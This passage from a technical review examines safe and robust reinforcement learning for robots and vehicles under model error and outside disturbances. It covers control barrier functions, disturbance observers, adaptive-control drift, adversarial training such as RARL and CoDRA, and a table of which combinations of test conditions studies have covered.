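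Ganguly and colleagues also claim the first sublinear bounds on regret and violation in this setting, though two papers from 2023 have similar results. Xiong and colleagues extend their method to safe zero-sum Markov games in an appendix. *Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves bounds of order √T on both regret and constraint violation in a constrained two-player game with unknown transition rules. Those bounds require the players' transitions to be independent, so they don't cover an opponent that disturbs the agent's own system. RHC-UCRL seems new in combining continuous states, a learned model with explicit epistemic uncertainty, an opponent that acts on the same system, and a bound on cumulative violation.

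### The CartPole and Pendulum experiments

Ganguly and colleagues compared RHC-UCRL with RH-UCRL on two simulated tasks. In CartPole, the adversary alters the cart's velocity and the pole's angular velocity at every step. Each step's cost is the cart's distance from the centre, and the total cost of an episode must not exceed 30. Over a full episode of 500 steps, the cart can therefore average at most 0.06 units from the centre, on a track that extends 2.4 units to either side.

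RHC-UCRL's reward came close to the maximum of 500 after about 4,000 episodes, and its cost stayed below 30. RH-UCRL's cost exceeded the limit after about 1,000 episodes and stayed above it. The low costs at the start of training may reflect short episodes rather than caution, since cost has little time to build up when an episode ends early.

RHC-UCRL also earned slightly more reward than RH-UCRL, so RH-UCRL evidently had not found the best policy for the task without a budget. The penalty may have helped the agent balance the pole, since a cart near the centre is less likely to run off the track. Reward and safety hardly conflict in this task, so it is an easy test for a penalty method.

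In Pendulum, the agent applies a torque to keep a pendulum upright while the adversary alters its angle and angular velocity. Each step with the pendulum's height below 0.7 counts as 1 toward the safety limit. If the height is 1 when upright, that means a lean of more than about 46 degrees. RHC-UCRL stayed within the limit but earned less reward than RH-UCRL, which remained over it.

The comparison shows that an agent with a penalty for cost incurs less cost than one without. It does not show whether the adversary or the optimism contributed to safety, because RH-UCRL has both and lacks only the constraint. Ganguly and colleagues left out methods for robust constrained MDPs because those address a different kind of uncertainty. Comparing RHC-UCRL with a version trained without an adversary, or with DRAC, would have been more informative. Ganguly and colleagues also report no test against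 a newly trained adversary of the kind Curi and colleagues used.

The experiments do not meet the theorem's assumptions either. The theorem requires that a small change in the state changes the agent's action only slightly. In CartPole the agent can only push left or right with full force, so any policy that uses both actions must switch abruptly somewhere.

Calibration is a more general problem. Curi and colleagues can guarantee it when f belongs to a known family of smooth functions and the designer has a bound on how rough f can be. For complex robots, both papers use an ensemble, a group of neural networks trained on the same task, and take the disagreement between them as the epistemic uncertainty. Curi and colleagues corrected the ensemble's confidence after each episode using a held-out tenth of the data, and they fixed β at 1. If the errors followed a normal distribution with standard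 deviation σ, about a third of them would still fall outside the resulting range of ±σ.

Past episodes also provide little information about states the agent has never visited. If all the networks make the same mistake there, their predictions agree and σ is small. The optimistic agent then has no reason to explore, the pessimistic adversary underestimates the danger, and the true system may lie outside the plausible set. σ can also be too small after training if a robot that has learned its own mass picks up a heavy load. The small σ made the robot's policy efficient, but it was estimated without the load, so the guarantee covers the load only if the adversary could change the mass during training.

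## A race car that estimates its model error and its disturbance as it drives

A robot that picks up a heavy load after training needs a way to detect that its model has become wrong. In *Disturbance Observer-based Control Barrier Functions with Residual Model Learning*, Kalaria, Lin and Dolan (2024) built a safety filter that does this while the agent is still learning, and tested it on a one-tenth-scale race car. The filter compares the car's predicted and actual motion many times a second and uses the difference to decide which actions are safe.

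### Control barrier functions

The designer first chooses a safety margin h, such as the distance to an obstacle. It is a *control barrier function* if, in every safe state, some allowed action satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −βh

where β is a positive constant. With β = 1 per second, h may fall at a rate of 2 per second when it equals 2, but it may not fall at all once it reaches zero. As long as the agent's actions satisfy the condition, h shrinks at most exponentially and never becomes negative.

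Like the game-based filter of Oh and colleagues, this filter replaces an action that fails the condition with the closest one that satisfies it. For a system of the form

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u + d

the condition is linear in the action u, so finding the closest safe action is a *quadratic program*, a type of problem that a computer can solve quickly. The agent then learns from the action the car actually took, which encourages it to propose safe actions itself.

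This filter uses an estimate of the present value of d, which stands for everything the nominal model gets wrong, including outside pushes. Oh and colleagues' filter is instead designed for the worst disturbance. Suppose a car approaches a line it must not cross, and its policy always chooses the highest speed the filter allows. The agent sets the speed directly, but the floor and the wind together add an unexpected 0.5 metres per second towards the line. The table gives the result for β = 1, using the author's own arithmetic.

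| What the filter assumes about the drift | Top speed allowed, h metres from the line | Where the car ends up |
|---|---|---|
| No drift | h | 0.5 m over the line |
| Estimate of 0.4 | h − 0.4 | 0.1 m over the line |
| Estimate of 0.4 plus a margin of 0.1 | h − 0.5 | At the line |
| Worst case of 2 | h − 2 | 1.5 m short of the line |

Estimating the model error and disturbance lets the car use far more of the space than a worst-case bound does, but it guarantees safety only if the filter also allows for error in the estimate.

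A real car's motor sets its acceleration, which does not immediately change its distance to the line. The designer therefore applies the same kind of condition twice, first to h and then to dh/dt + βh. If the car is 2 metres from the line and approaching it at 2 metres per second, and both constants are 1, it must brake at 2 metres per second squared or more. If it can brake at no more than 1.5, no action satisfies the condition, although braking at 1 would stop the car in time. Then h is not a valid barrier function for this car, and the designer has to find another one or change the constants.

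### The disturbance observer

The estimate comes from a *disturbance observer*, which runs a copy of the nominal model alongside the real system. The race car's version goes back to *Adaptive Robust Quadratic Programs using Control Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Zhao, Mao and colleagues, 2020). After each interval of length T, the observer compares the copy's state with the measured one. The difference divided by T is approximately the total error d during that interval. If the car's speed is 0.02 metres per second below the prediction after 10 milliseconds, the estimated error is a deceleration of about 2 metres per second squared. The observer then adds this estimate to the copy's equations and repeats the process.

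Zhao and colleagues prove that, from the second interval on, the error of the estimate is at most

γ(T) = 2√n × ηT + √n × (1 − e^(−aT)) × θ

Here n is the number of state variables, η is the fastest rate at which d can change, and θ is the largest size of d. The constant a determines how strongly the observer pulls the copy back towards the measured state. The first term accounts for how much d may have changed since the last interval, which is the one the estimate describes. The second is needed because the formula slightly underestimates d. For example, with a = 1 per second and T = 10 milliseconds, the estimate for a constant d of 0.5 is 0.495.

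A shorter interval makes both terms smaller. In Zhao and colleagues' example, a car follows another one while subject to a disturbance of up to 1.96 metres per second squared that oscillates ten times a second. They list a bound of 2.98 for an interval of 10 milliseconds and 0.298 for 1 millisecond. The 10-millisecond bound is larger than the disturbance, so the observer guarantees little unless it samples fast. Sensor noise limits how fast it can sample. With an interval of 1 millisecond, a speed reading that is off by 0.01 metres per second appears in the estimate as a disturbance of 10 metres per second squared.

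The bound γ enters the barrier condition as a margin. Write ∇h for the gradient of h, which measures how strongly each state variable affects it. The filter requires

∇h · (f + gu + d̂) − |∇h|γ ≥ −βh

where d̂ is the estimate. The true d differs from d̂ by at most γ, so it can lower the left-hand side by at most |∇h|γ compared with using d̂ alone. Every action that passes this test therefore also satisfies the true condition. The argument covers model error and disturbance together because the observer does not need to know which of the two has pushed the car.

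*Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning Using Disturbance-Observer-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Cheng, Zhao and Hovakimyan, 2022) applied this filter to reinforcement learning and extended the proof to conditions that need more than one derivative. Cheng and colleagues compared it with a filter that learns the error from data using Gaussian processes, a statistical method that also estimates its own uncertainty. In simulations of a wheeled robot on slippery ground, the observer-based filter had no violations in 200 training episodes, while the Gaussian-process filter had a 12 per cent violation rate in its first 50. Cheng and colleagues note that the Gaussian-process method calculates its error bound incorrectly and can set it too low when data are scarce, so a properly calibrated version might have done better.

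On a simulated drone, the observer's filter had a violation rate of 15.8 per cent in the first 500 episodes and 2.6 per cent in the next 500, and reached zero only after 1,500. The learned filter's rate fell from 91.4 to 40.4 per cent over 2,000 episodes. The observer's estimation error was within 5 per cent from the start, so poor estimation hardly explains its filter's violations. Cheng and colleagues say that nobody had verified that their h was a valid barrier function given the drone's limited thrust, and that the guarantee therefore no longer holds.

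### Residual model learning

An observer keeps almost no information from earlier steps and does not use the fact that a mass stays the same. The agent in the corridor survived larger disturbances by using that fact, and *residual model learning* uses it too. A neural network takes the state x and predicts two corrections to the nominal model, Δf(x) and Δg(x). After every step, the trainer adjusts the network to reduce the gap between predicted and actual motion. The network learns whatever part of the error repeats in the same state with the same action, so it cannot learn a gust that comes from a different side each time the car passes.

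The correction Δg matters because some errors depend on the action. Suppose a car is heavy enough that every command produces 30 per cent less acceleration than the nominal model predicts. When the car speeds up with a command of 3 metres per second squared, it accelerates at only 2.1, and the observer estimates a disturbance of −0.9. If the filter then evaluates a braking command of −3, it adds the −0.9 and predicts a deceleration of 3.9, but the real car would decelerate at only 2.1. The observer corrects its estimate one interval later, but its error bound does not cover the mistake, because the proofs assume that g is known exactly. A network that has learned the 30 per cent loss predicts 2.1 immediately.

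In the combined filter, the observer runs on the corrected model and estimates only the error the network leaves. Kalaria and colleagues argue that an observer alone converges slowly when it must compensate for both a bad model and wind. This fits poorly with Zhao and colleagues' result that the estimate is accurate after a single interval. A better reason to add the network is that the remaining error is smaller and varies less, which lowers θ and η and therefore the margin.

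Kalaria and colleagues do not prove a theorem about the combination. Their printed barrier condition includes the estimate d̂ but not the margin, so the filter belongs in the second row of the table. However, their pseudocode passes the error bound to the filter, so their program may have used the bound. To apply the earlier proof to the combination, a designer would also need to know how fast the remaining error can change while the network is learning, since every update changes that error.

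*Safe Exploration Method for Reinforcement Learning under Existence of Disturbance* (Okawa, Sasaki and colleagues, 2022) proves a guarantee against both model error and disturbance, but its agent doesn't adapt its estimate of either. The agent knows a linear model, a bound on that model's error in all states, and the mean and spread of a Gaussian disturbance. It explores only if the predicted next state is far enough from every limit, and otherwise takes a cautious action that the designer has prepared. Each step is then safe with at least the required probability. If that probability is 99 per cent, the error bound is 0.2 and the disturbance has a standard deviation of 0.1, the predicted state must be at least 0.2 + 2.33 × 0.1, or about 0.43, from every limit. The 0.2 margin for model error stays the same however much experience the agent gains.

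### The experiments

Kalaria and colleagues first tested their filter in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot must reach a goal, press a button or push a box without touching obstacles. They used a simple robot called Point and a two-wheeled one called Car, which skids more. The nominal model had errors of 50 per cent. A simulated wind accelerated the Car robot by 2.5 metres per second squared and the Point robot by a tenth of that, and the wind's direction turned at a steady 5 hertz. If that means five full turns a second, the wind on the Car robot changed by about 0.8 metres per second squared every 10 milliseconds. The agent faced model error and wind at the same time, whereas the tests of DRAC and RH-UCRL never exposed an already trained policy to both model error and disturbance at once.

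The experiments compared five versions of the agent, all with the same learning algorithm and a limit of 25 time steps in violation of the constraints per 2,000-step episode. The version without a filter ended with negative rewards on the Point robot's tasks. Adding a filter based on the nominal model alone helped, but the agent still did not learn an efficient policy. Adding either the observer or the network raised the reward further, and the version with both had the highest reward on every task with both robots.

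These results support using both parts together, but they do not show which part handles which threat, because every version faced the same mixture of model error and wind. Runs with only wind or only model error would have separated the two. The budget also means the experiment tests cumulative safety, although the barrier condition is meant to keep the agent safe at every step.

For the hardware test, the car drove back and forth between two points in an arena 4.2 metres square, with a forbidden circle of radius 0.8 metres in the middle. The agent had already learned in a simulator to reach its goal without hitting the walls, but that training did not include the circle. Each version then trained for ten minutes on the real car, this time with a target of zero violations. Trip times are averages over the last five minutes.

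| Version | Average trip | Time steps in violation per trip |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 5.42 s | 146.1 |
| Filter with residual network | 3.42 s | 7.33 |
| Filter with observer | 3.47 s | 2.60 |
| Filter with both | 3.37 s | 2.07 |

The filter and the observer provided most of the safety. The version with the observer had 65 per cent fewer violations than the version with the network. Adding the network to the observer removed another 20 per cent and shortened the trip by 3 per cent, but Kalaria and colleagues give no spread for these averages, so differences this small could be due to chance. The table also lacks a filter that uses only the nominal model, so it doesn't show how much of the drop from 146.1 the barrier condition achieves without any estimate.

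Even the best version was in violation for about two time steps per trip, so it did not achieve stepwise safety. Kalaria and colleagues describe no fan or other deliberate disturbance in the arena. The experiment mainly tests the car's response to model error, because the simple model is a poor description of the tyres and floor.

### Rohrs's counterexample

Control engineers have known since the 1980s that adaptation can cause a failure. Stability proofs for classical adaptive controllers assume that the real system matches one of the models the controller can adapt to. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) cites examples from 1979 onwards in which dynamics outside those models, or particular kinds of disturbance, made such controllers unstable. In the best-known example, published by Rohrs and colleagues in 1985, a controller that was stable in theory failed when it faced both unmodelled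 dynamics and a small persistent disturbance.

A simpler example, with the author's own numbers, has the same mechanism. A controller has to hold a car at a marked point on top of a small hill. Let x be the car's distance from the point in metres. Its speed is

dx/dt = ax + u + v

where a is an unknown constant that depends on the slope, u is the command to the motor, and v is a disturbance. The controller uses u = −kx. It does not know how large k has to be, so it raises k for as long as the car is off the point, at a rate of 10x² per second. Suppose a is really 1 and k starts at 2. Without a disturbance, the car returns to the point, x goes to zero, and k levels off.

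Now add a detail that the model leaves out. The motor responds to a command with a lag of about 0.2 seconds, and as a result the real car is stable only if k stays below 16.2. The lag alone does no harm. If the car starts 20 centimetres from the point, k levels off below 2.5. A steady push of 0.2 metres per second does no harm alone either, because without the lag the car is stable however large k becomes. With both, the controller fails as follows:

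1. The push holds the car slightly off the point, at x = 0.2/(k − 1). At first this is 20 centimetres.
2. Because x is not zero, k rises. A larger k brings the car closer to the point but never quite to it, so k never stops rising. This is *parameter drift*.
3. After about 49 minutes, k passes 16.2. The car is then only 1.3 centimetres from the point, and the controller has apparently never worked better.
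4. The lag now makes the car overshoot by more each time. Larger swings make k rise faster, which makes the swings larger still.

*A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) explains drift as a form of *windup*. The adaptive parameter adds up past errors, and a lasting disturbance keeps producing new ones.

Several remedies limit this accumulation. A *dead zone* switches adaptation off when the error is small enough that a disturbance could have caused it. If the controller stops raising k once the car is within 10 centimetres of the point, k stops at 3. This works for steady pushes of up to about 1.5 metres per second. A stronger push would need a k above 16.2 to hold the car that close. *Leakage* continually reduces the parameter towards zero. If k loses 1 per cent of its value per second, it settles at about 4.1 under the push. But k also decays in calm conditions,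 and the car then comes to rest about 3 centimetres from the point.

*Projection* keeps the parameter within fixed limits. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues, 2013) proves that with projection, the state of a system with one main variable stays bounded for a whole class of unmodelled dynamics, including Rohrs's example. The designer must set the parameter's upper limit high enough for every possible a and low enough for the hidden dynamics. If a can be anything between −1 and 1 and the car should return to the point at a rate of 1 per second, the limit on k must lie between 2 and 16.2. Adaptation therefore still requires some advance knowledge of what the model leaves out. The proof also doesn't cover outside disturbances, and a bounded state may still be far outside a safety limit.

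The controller in *DADS Under Unknown Input Coefficients* (2025) combines a dead zone with a gain that grows only while the error is large. In a simulation with a persistent sinusoidal disturbance, the controller's parameter did not drift and the state settled close to the target. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* describes unmodelled dynamics as considerably harder to withstand than bounded disturbances or parameters that change over time.

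The race car's observer cannot drift as k does, because it calculates its estimate afresh from the latest prediction error. But a lag in the motor would still disrupt the estimate, because the total error would jump whenever the command did, and the bound γ is valid only if that error changes at a limited rate. The residual network is more like k in its tendency to drift, since its weights accumulate the effect of every past step and the printed update rule includes no dead zone, leakage or projection.

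### Newer methods under unknown disturbances

Even with an accurate estimate, the car cannot counteract a disturbance that is too strong for its actuators. In *BRACE*, Choi, Schmid and colleagues (2026) derive the threshold of disturbance strength for any given barrier function. Every safe state has an allowed action that satisfies the barrier condition as long as the disturbance is below this threshold. Above it, at least one safe state has no such action when the disturbance acts in a particular direction. They conclude that the agent should use its estimate to choose a different route, away from places where the wind blows towards an obstacle.

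The agent flies a small drone to a goal past obstacles, through zones with different unknown winds. It estimates the wind from the gap between predicted and actual positions, using one filter that reacts quickly and another that averages over a longer time. Twice a second, a learned policy uses the estimate to choose a new velocity, which a conventional controller tracks. In simulation, the wind's force ranged from 10 to 50 per cent of the drone's weight. With four wind zones, the drone reached its goal without a collision in 59.4 per cent of flights, compared with 45.1 per cent for a learned policy without the estimate. In a simulated city with a wind field based on measurements, the figures were 92.8 and 72.6 per cent.

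Choi and colleagues then flew a real 27-gram drone past virtual obstacles while leaf blowers pushed it with a force of roughly 20 to 60 per cent of its weight. They did not retrain the policy, so the drone faced the simulator's errors as well as the wind. With all four blowers on the same side, it succeeded in 13 of 20 flights with the estimate and 5 of 20 without. With two blowers on each side, it succeeded in 16 flights with the estimate and 11 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

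Choi and colleagues use 2,500 simulated flights to calculate a lower bound of 57.8 per cent on BRACE's success rate in the four wind zones, but BRACE offers no safety guarantee before deployment. The bound applies only to winds drawn from the same distribution as in the simulation and to a drone that behaves like the simulated one, so it does not cover a heavier drone or stronger winds.

In *CAPSULE*, Narava, Verma and colleagues (2026) put a margin for uncertainty back into the barrier condition. They train an ensemble of networks on recorded data before the agent starts to explore, and report fewer violations than existing methods at a similar reward. But their margin is the average of the noise levels that the networks predict. It leaves out the disagreement between the networks, which is the usual sign that the model lacks data. The printed formula also subtracts the margin from the predicted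 state in every case. For a car whose position increases towards a line, this moves the prediction away from the line and makes the action look safer than it is. If no action meets the condition, the filter relaxes it at a penalty, so the agent keeps moving but without the guarantee. The ensemble does not change after training, so its predictions would not account for a load that the robot picks up later.

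## Does training against pushes protect against a wrong mass?

The filters in the last section keep estimating what is wrong while the robot works, but many robots run a policy that stays fixed after training. A designer can prepare such a policy for a heavy load by varying the mass in the simulator, but only if someone has anticipated the load. It would be simpler if a policy trained to withstand pushes could also cope with a wrong mass. Several groups have tested trained policies against both, though nearly always one at a time.

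### The claim of 2017

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots against an adversary that pushes on them. Following H-infinity control, they treated modelling errors as extra forces. For example, a floor with more friction than expected acts like a force on the feet against the direction of motion. They argue that nobody can list every parameter that might be wrong, but that a policy that withstands all disturbing forces should also withstand changes in mass and friction.

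Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL) is a zero-sum game in which an agent and an adversary train in turn. The agent improves its policy for a while against a fixed adversary, then the adversary improves against the fixed agent. The designer limits the size of the adversary's forces because the agent learns nothing from an adversary that always wins.

Pinto and colleagues used five simulated robots, including a pole on a cart, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker. They trained 50 policies per task with different random seeds, and compared RARL with the same learning algorithm without an adversary. In one test they froze each policy and trained a new adversary against it. In another they changed the robot's mass or the floor's friction, and for two robots they changed both together. RARL's policies earned more reward in both tests, including for most of the combinations of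 mass and friction tried on those two robots.

No test combined a wrong parameter with an outside force. The tests measured only reward, since the tasks had no safety limits, and no policy trained on random masses was included. RARL's policies also had a higher average reward on four of the robots when the robots were unchanged and there were no pushes. Some of their advantage with a wrong mass may therefore come from better training in general. When Pinto and colleagues compared only the best policy from each method under these conditions, RARL was 7 to 8 per cent ahead on two robots, level on the pole and slightly behind on the other two. The adversary may have helped mainly by making failed training runs less common.

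### An adversary with less reason to push hard

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, describe a weakness of RARL for which they cite several earlier works, among them Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*. The adversary can learn faster than the agent, and its pushes then become so strong that training turns unstable. Their own method, CoDRA, changes what the two sides compete over. The agent tries to minimise, and the adversary to maximise, the ratio

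(total cost) / (total squared disturbance)

where both totals are discounted. Doubling every push quadruples the denominator, so it pays the adversary only if the cost more than quadruples. The agent treats the denominator as given and simply tries to reduce its cost. The ratio therefore affects the agent only through the pushes it meets in training. It resembles the amplification that H-infinity control limits, but Lee and Lee stress that it gives no such guarantee, because it describes one particular adversary instead of the worst possible one.

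An adversary can maximise the ratio as written by doing almost nothing. The pole starts slightly off balance, so there is some cost even without a disturbance. Suppose this cost is 0.1 and each unit of squared disturbance adds 3. With a total squared disturbance of z, the ratio is 0.1/z + 3, which grows without limit as z shrinks. Lee and Lee's program avoids this because it includes a constant of 1, added to keep the calculation stable. In effect, the adversary then maximises (cost + 1)/(z + 1). In the example, this rises from 1.1 towards 3 as the pushes grow, so the adversary gains by pushing. It would not gain if each unit of squared disturbance added less than 1.1 to the cost.

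### Two pendulums with different answers

Lee and Lee tested CoDRA on a cart with a single pole and on a cart with a double pendulum, which is two poles hinged end to end. The cost depends on the angles, the cart's distance from the centre and the agent's effort. If the double pendulum falls, the episode ends with a penalty of 10. The adversary pushes sideways on the single pole or on the upper pole of the double pendulum.

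The researchers removed the adversary for testing. In the force test, they kept all masses normal and applied a constant sideways force of 0 to 6 units to the same pole. In the mass test, they changed the masses and applied no force. On the double pendulum, each pole had half, normal or double mass, which gives nine combinations. They trained each method with 20 seeds and compared CoDRA with six others, including RARL, domain randomization over the masses, and training against a random force.

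On the double pendulum, CoDRA had the lowest cost at every force level. With a force of 4, the pendulum fell in 8 per cent of CoDRA's episodes and in 54 to 100 per cent of episodes with the five methods in the main comparison. With a force of 6, which was more than CoDRA's adversary could produce in training, the pendulum fell in 78 per cent of CoDRA's episodes, and CoDRA's lead over RARL was only marginally significant.

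CoDRA also had the lowest cost in eight of the nine mass combinations, although its adversary never changed a mass. In the ninth, with a light lower pole and a heavy upper one, its average cost was 6.17. Every other method in the main comparison except RARL had a lower cost there, the lowest being 1.65. CoDRA averaged 0.89 over all nine combinations, which implies about 0.23 for the other eight. Training against a random force averaged 1.28 over all nine. The difference between 0.89 and 1.28 could be due to chance because results varied so much between seeds, so the mass test does not establish that a learned adversary is better than random pushes.

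The domain randomization agent trained on masses covering all nine combinations but still had higher costs than CoDRA in eight of them. This comparison is less informative than it looks, because the agent had evidently not learned the basic task as well in the 100,000 training steps. Its cost was about 13 times CoDRA's even with normal masses and no force.

The results differ on the single pendulum, which most methods learned to balance well. The next table shows average costs, so lower is better. The worst combination of masses comes from a grid in which the pole's mass ranged from a quarter to four times its normal value, and the cart's from half to double.

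| Training | Normal mass, no force | Normal mass, force of 6 | Worst masses, no force |
|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 0.6 | 28.8 | 19.4 |
| Random masses | 0.8 | 53.6 | 11.8 |
| Random force | 1.5 | 41.0 | 39.2 |
| RARL | 0.6 | 28.5 | 21.9 |
| CoDRA | 1.9 | 34.1 | 16.7 |

Here an agent trained on random masses had the lowest cost in the mass test and the highest in the force test. The agent trained with random forces had the highest cost in the mass test, about twice that of an agent trained without perturbations. RARL did not reduce the cost in the mass test either, which does not fit well with the 2017 claim, though Pinto and colleagues used a different learning algorithm and a different range of masses. The costs vary so much between seeds that CoDRA's differences from the best method in each column are not statistically significant. The test force of 6 is also well above the 2.5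 units available to the adversaries on this task, so the policies trained against them were tested with a stronger push than any in training.

### How often a safety filter had to intervene

A designer can also measure what a policy can withstand by counting how often a safety filter overrides it. In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) trained agents that choose both an action and how long to hold it. Longer holds require less communication but leave more time for something to go wrong.

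Their filter, which they call *run-time assurance*, uses a linear model with the nominal mass to predict a critical quantity, such as the pole's angle, at the end of each hold. If the prediction exceeds a threshold, the filter replaces the agent's action with that of a conventional backup controller and uses the shortest possible hold. The proof covers the backup controller on the linear model and ignores disturbances, so experiments are needed to show how the filter performs with a wrong mass or an outside push.

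Haroon and colleagues made the robots 30 per cent lighter or heavier than the nominal model in one set of tests and added disturbances in another. The weaker and stronger steady pushes were 10 and 25 per cent of the agent's maximum for the pendulum, 5 and 10 per cent for the cart and pole, and 10 and 20 per cent for a drone that moves in a vertical plane. The results below are the percentages of the agent's decisions that the filter overrode.

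| Training and test | Pendulum | Cart and pole | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal mass in training, 30% lighter in test | 30.5% | 13.9% | 0.2% |
| Normal mass in training, 30% heavier in test | 5.0% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Random masses in training, 30% lighter in test | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Random masses in training, 30% heavier in test | 6.4% | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Weaker steady push | 26.5% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
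| Stronger steady push | 88.5% | 10.1% | 1.1% |

According to Haroon and colleagues, every episode with the filter ended safely, but under the stronger steady push the backup controller controlled the pendulum for almost nine decisions in ten. The safe outcomes therefore reflect the backup controller more than the learned policy. A torque oscillating twice a second, with the same peak as that push, led to overrides in 77 per cent of the pendulum's decisions, and random kicks of that size led to overrides in 38 per cent.

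Domain randomization, with masses between 60 and 140 per cent of normal, almost eliminated interventions on the lighter pendulum and the lighter cart and pole, but it did not help with the heavier pendulum. The drone's low intervention figures under pushes are weak evidence of robustness, because the disturbance changed its thrust while the filter mainly monitored its tilt. The same applies to a more detailed simulated drone with 12 state variables, on which the filter never intervened in either kind of test.

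Haroon and colleagues do not say which policy they tested under disturbances. Their figures for the undisturbed case match those of the policy trained on random masses to every printed digit, and differ from those of the policy trained on the normal mass. If they used the random-mass policy, then a pendulum policy that needed no help with a mass 30 per cent too low needed help with most decisions under a steady push. They give no figure for the other policy under the same push, so it is unclear whether training on random masses made the policy better or worse at handling it. The robustness tests used one training seed and 100 episodes per condition, and tested model error and disturbances separately.

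The study also tested a conventional controller that chooses the longest hold for which the nominal model predicts that the system will settle quickly enough. Random kicks barely affected it, but it failed on the pendulum and on the cart and pole when the true mass was 30 per cent below the nominal mass. The lighter pendulum responds about 43 per cent more strongly to the same torque, so holding a torque for the planned time moves it too far. When the pendulum was 30 per cent heavier than nominal, the controller could safely use longer holds than with the nominal mass.

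### Several sources of uncertainty in safe tasks

Researchers already have the software for a joint test. safe-control-gym, a suite by Yuan and colleagues, can disturb what the agent observes, add forces to its actions and change physical parameters such as the pole's length and mass. It also tracks safety limits. Robust Gymnasium (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a larger collection of simulated tasks, can disturb the observations, rewards, actions and physics.

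Wan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used safe-control-gym for both kinds of threat in *Fuz-RL*, which first appeared at NeurIPS in 2025. They argue that several sources of uncertainty can do more harm together than the sum of what each does alone. For example, if the drone in the corridor starts on the middle line, model error alone does no harm, but it increases how far gusts can carry the drone.

To allow for this, Fuz-RL weighs possible outcomes with a *fuzzy measure* m instead of probabilities. For two groups of outcomes A and B that do not overlap, the measure satisfies

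m(A or B) = m(A) + m(B) + λ × m(A) × m(B)

If λ is positive, the two groups together weigh more than the sum of their separate weights. Suppose a small deviation from the nominal model leads to a value of 10 and a large one to a value of 4, and each has a weight of 0.3. Their joint weight must be 1, so λ is about 4.4. The resulting average, a *Choquet integral*, gives the better outcome a weight of 0.3 and the worse one the remaining 0.7, for a value of 5.8. Wan and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the measure, planning with such averages is equivalent to solving a robust constrained MDP, so the planner doesn't have to search separately for the worst model.

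For this calculation, the training program adds random noise of several sizes to the state rather than simulating wrong masses or pushes. It then estimates the value of each noisy state and combines the estimates with weights from a neural network. In the printed version, the network's last step is a softmax function, which makes the separate weights sum to 1. This forces λ to be 0 and makes the fuzzy measure an ordinary probability distribution, so the method loses the feature that motivates it. In the example above, equal weights would be 0.5 each and the value would be 7, the plain average. The equivalence with a robust constrained MDP does not generally hold for this version. The proof in the appendix mentions a sigmoid function instead of softmax, so the actual program may differ.

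The experiments are still useful as a test of training on noisy states. Wan and colleagues added Fuz-RL to three existing safe reinforcement learning methods on four tasks, in which a cart and pole or a drone has to hold a position or follow a path. They used 10 seeds, with 10 episodes each. One test applied a long push to the agent's controls, and another added noise to physical parameters such as the drone's mass. They measured reward and how often the agent violated the safety limits. Of the 24 comparisons in these two tests, Fuz-RL lowered the violation rate in 20, left it unchanged in three and raised it in one.

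With Fuz-RL, one method's violation rate for the drone following a path fell from 81 to 64 per cent under pushes and from 58 to 38 per cent with noisy parameters. The drone was still far from safe in both tests. The parameter test may also differ from a test with a wrong mass. If the simulator draws new noise at every step, as "white noise" suggests, the drone's mass fluctuates in flight instead of staying at a wrong value.

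In comparisons that also included sensor noise, Fuz-RL earned more reward than Queeney and Benosman's risk-averse method in 83 per cent of cases and had fewer violations in 53 per cent. Its safety advantage is therefore slight.

Wan and colleagues also trained and tested agents under a mixture of sensor noise, pushes and noisy parameters. They show the results only as curves. They do not compare the harm from all three sources together with the sum of the separate harms, which would have tested their argument directly. Because the mixture includes sensor noise, the test cannot isolate the effect of a wrong mass combined with a push. For another set of tasks, they mention several sources of uncertainty in the captions but state in the text that the tests varied only the agent's observations.

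### Which combinations researchers have tried

The next table sorts the tests by what the agent faced in training and what it faced afterwards. "Mass" includes other physical parameters, such as friction. Earlier sections covered four of the studies, including Li and colleagues' study, which tested DRAC only against forces.

| Training | Test with force | Test with wrong mass | Test with both |
|---|---|---|---|
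| Neither | Pinto and colleagues; Lee and Lee; Wan and colleagues; Li and colleagues | Pinto and colleagues; Lee and Lee; Haroon and colleagues; Wan and colleagues | Empty |
| Force | Pinto and colleagues; Lee and Lee; Li and colleagues; Curi and colleagues | Pinto and colleagues; Lee and Lee | Choi and colleagues, with a model error of unknown size |
| Mass | Lee and Lee; probably Haroon and colleagues | Lee and Lee; Haroon and colleagues; Curi and colleagues | Empty |
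| Both | Empty | Empty | Wan and colleagues, with sensor noise as well; Kalaria and colleagues, while the agent was still learning |

Of the four empty cells, the two in the right-hand column matter most for joint robustness, because a policy that passes each test separately may still fail when model error and disturbance occur together, as in the corridor with bounds of 0.6 on each. The cell for training with force and testing with both is nearly empty, because Choi and colleagues did not vary their drone's mass or measure the simulator's error.

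The table's results for training with force and testing with a wrong mass come from tasks without a safety limit. Lee and Lee report falls only for the force test, and Pinto and colleagues report only reward. A policy can get a higher reward with a wrong mass and still have more accidents, if it does well enough in the remaining episodes.

Lee and Lee could fill the right-hand column without much work. They ran 15 test conditions on the double pendulum, and testing seven levels of force at each of nine mass combinations would make 63. That is about four times as much testing, but they could use the policies they have already trained. They could also record falls in every condition.

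### Why the protection might carry over, and why it might not

Pinto and colleagues' argument works best when the adversary can produce the same motion that a wrong parameter would. Their hopper experiment comes close. The adversary learned to push upward while the hopper's foot is on the ground, which reduces the friction under the foot much as a slippery floor would. An agent trained against this adversary practices on something like a slippery floor, even though the simulated floor never changes.

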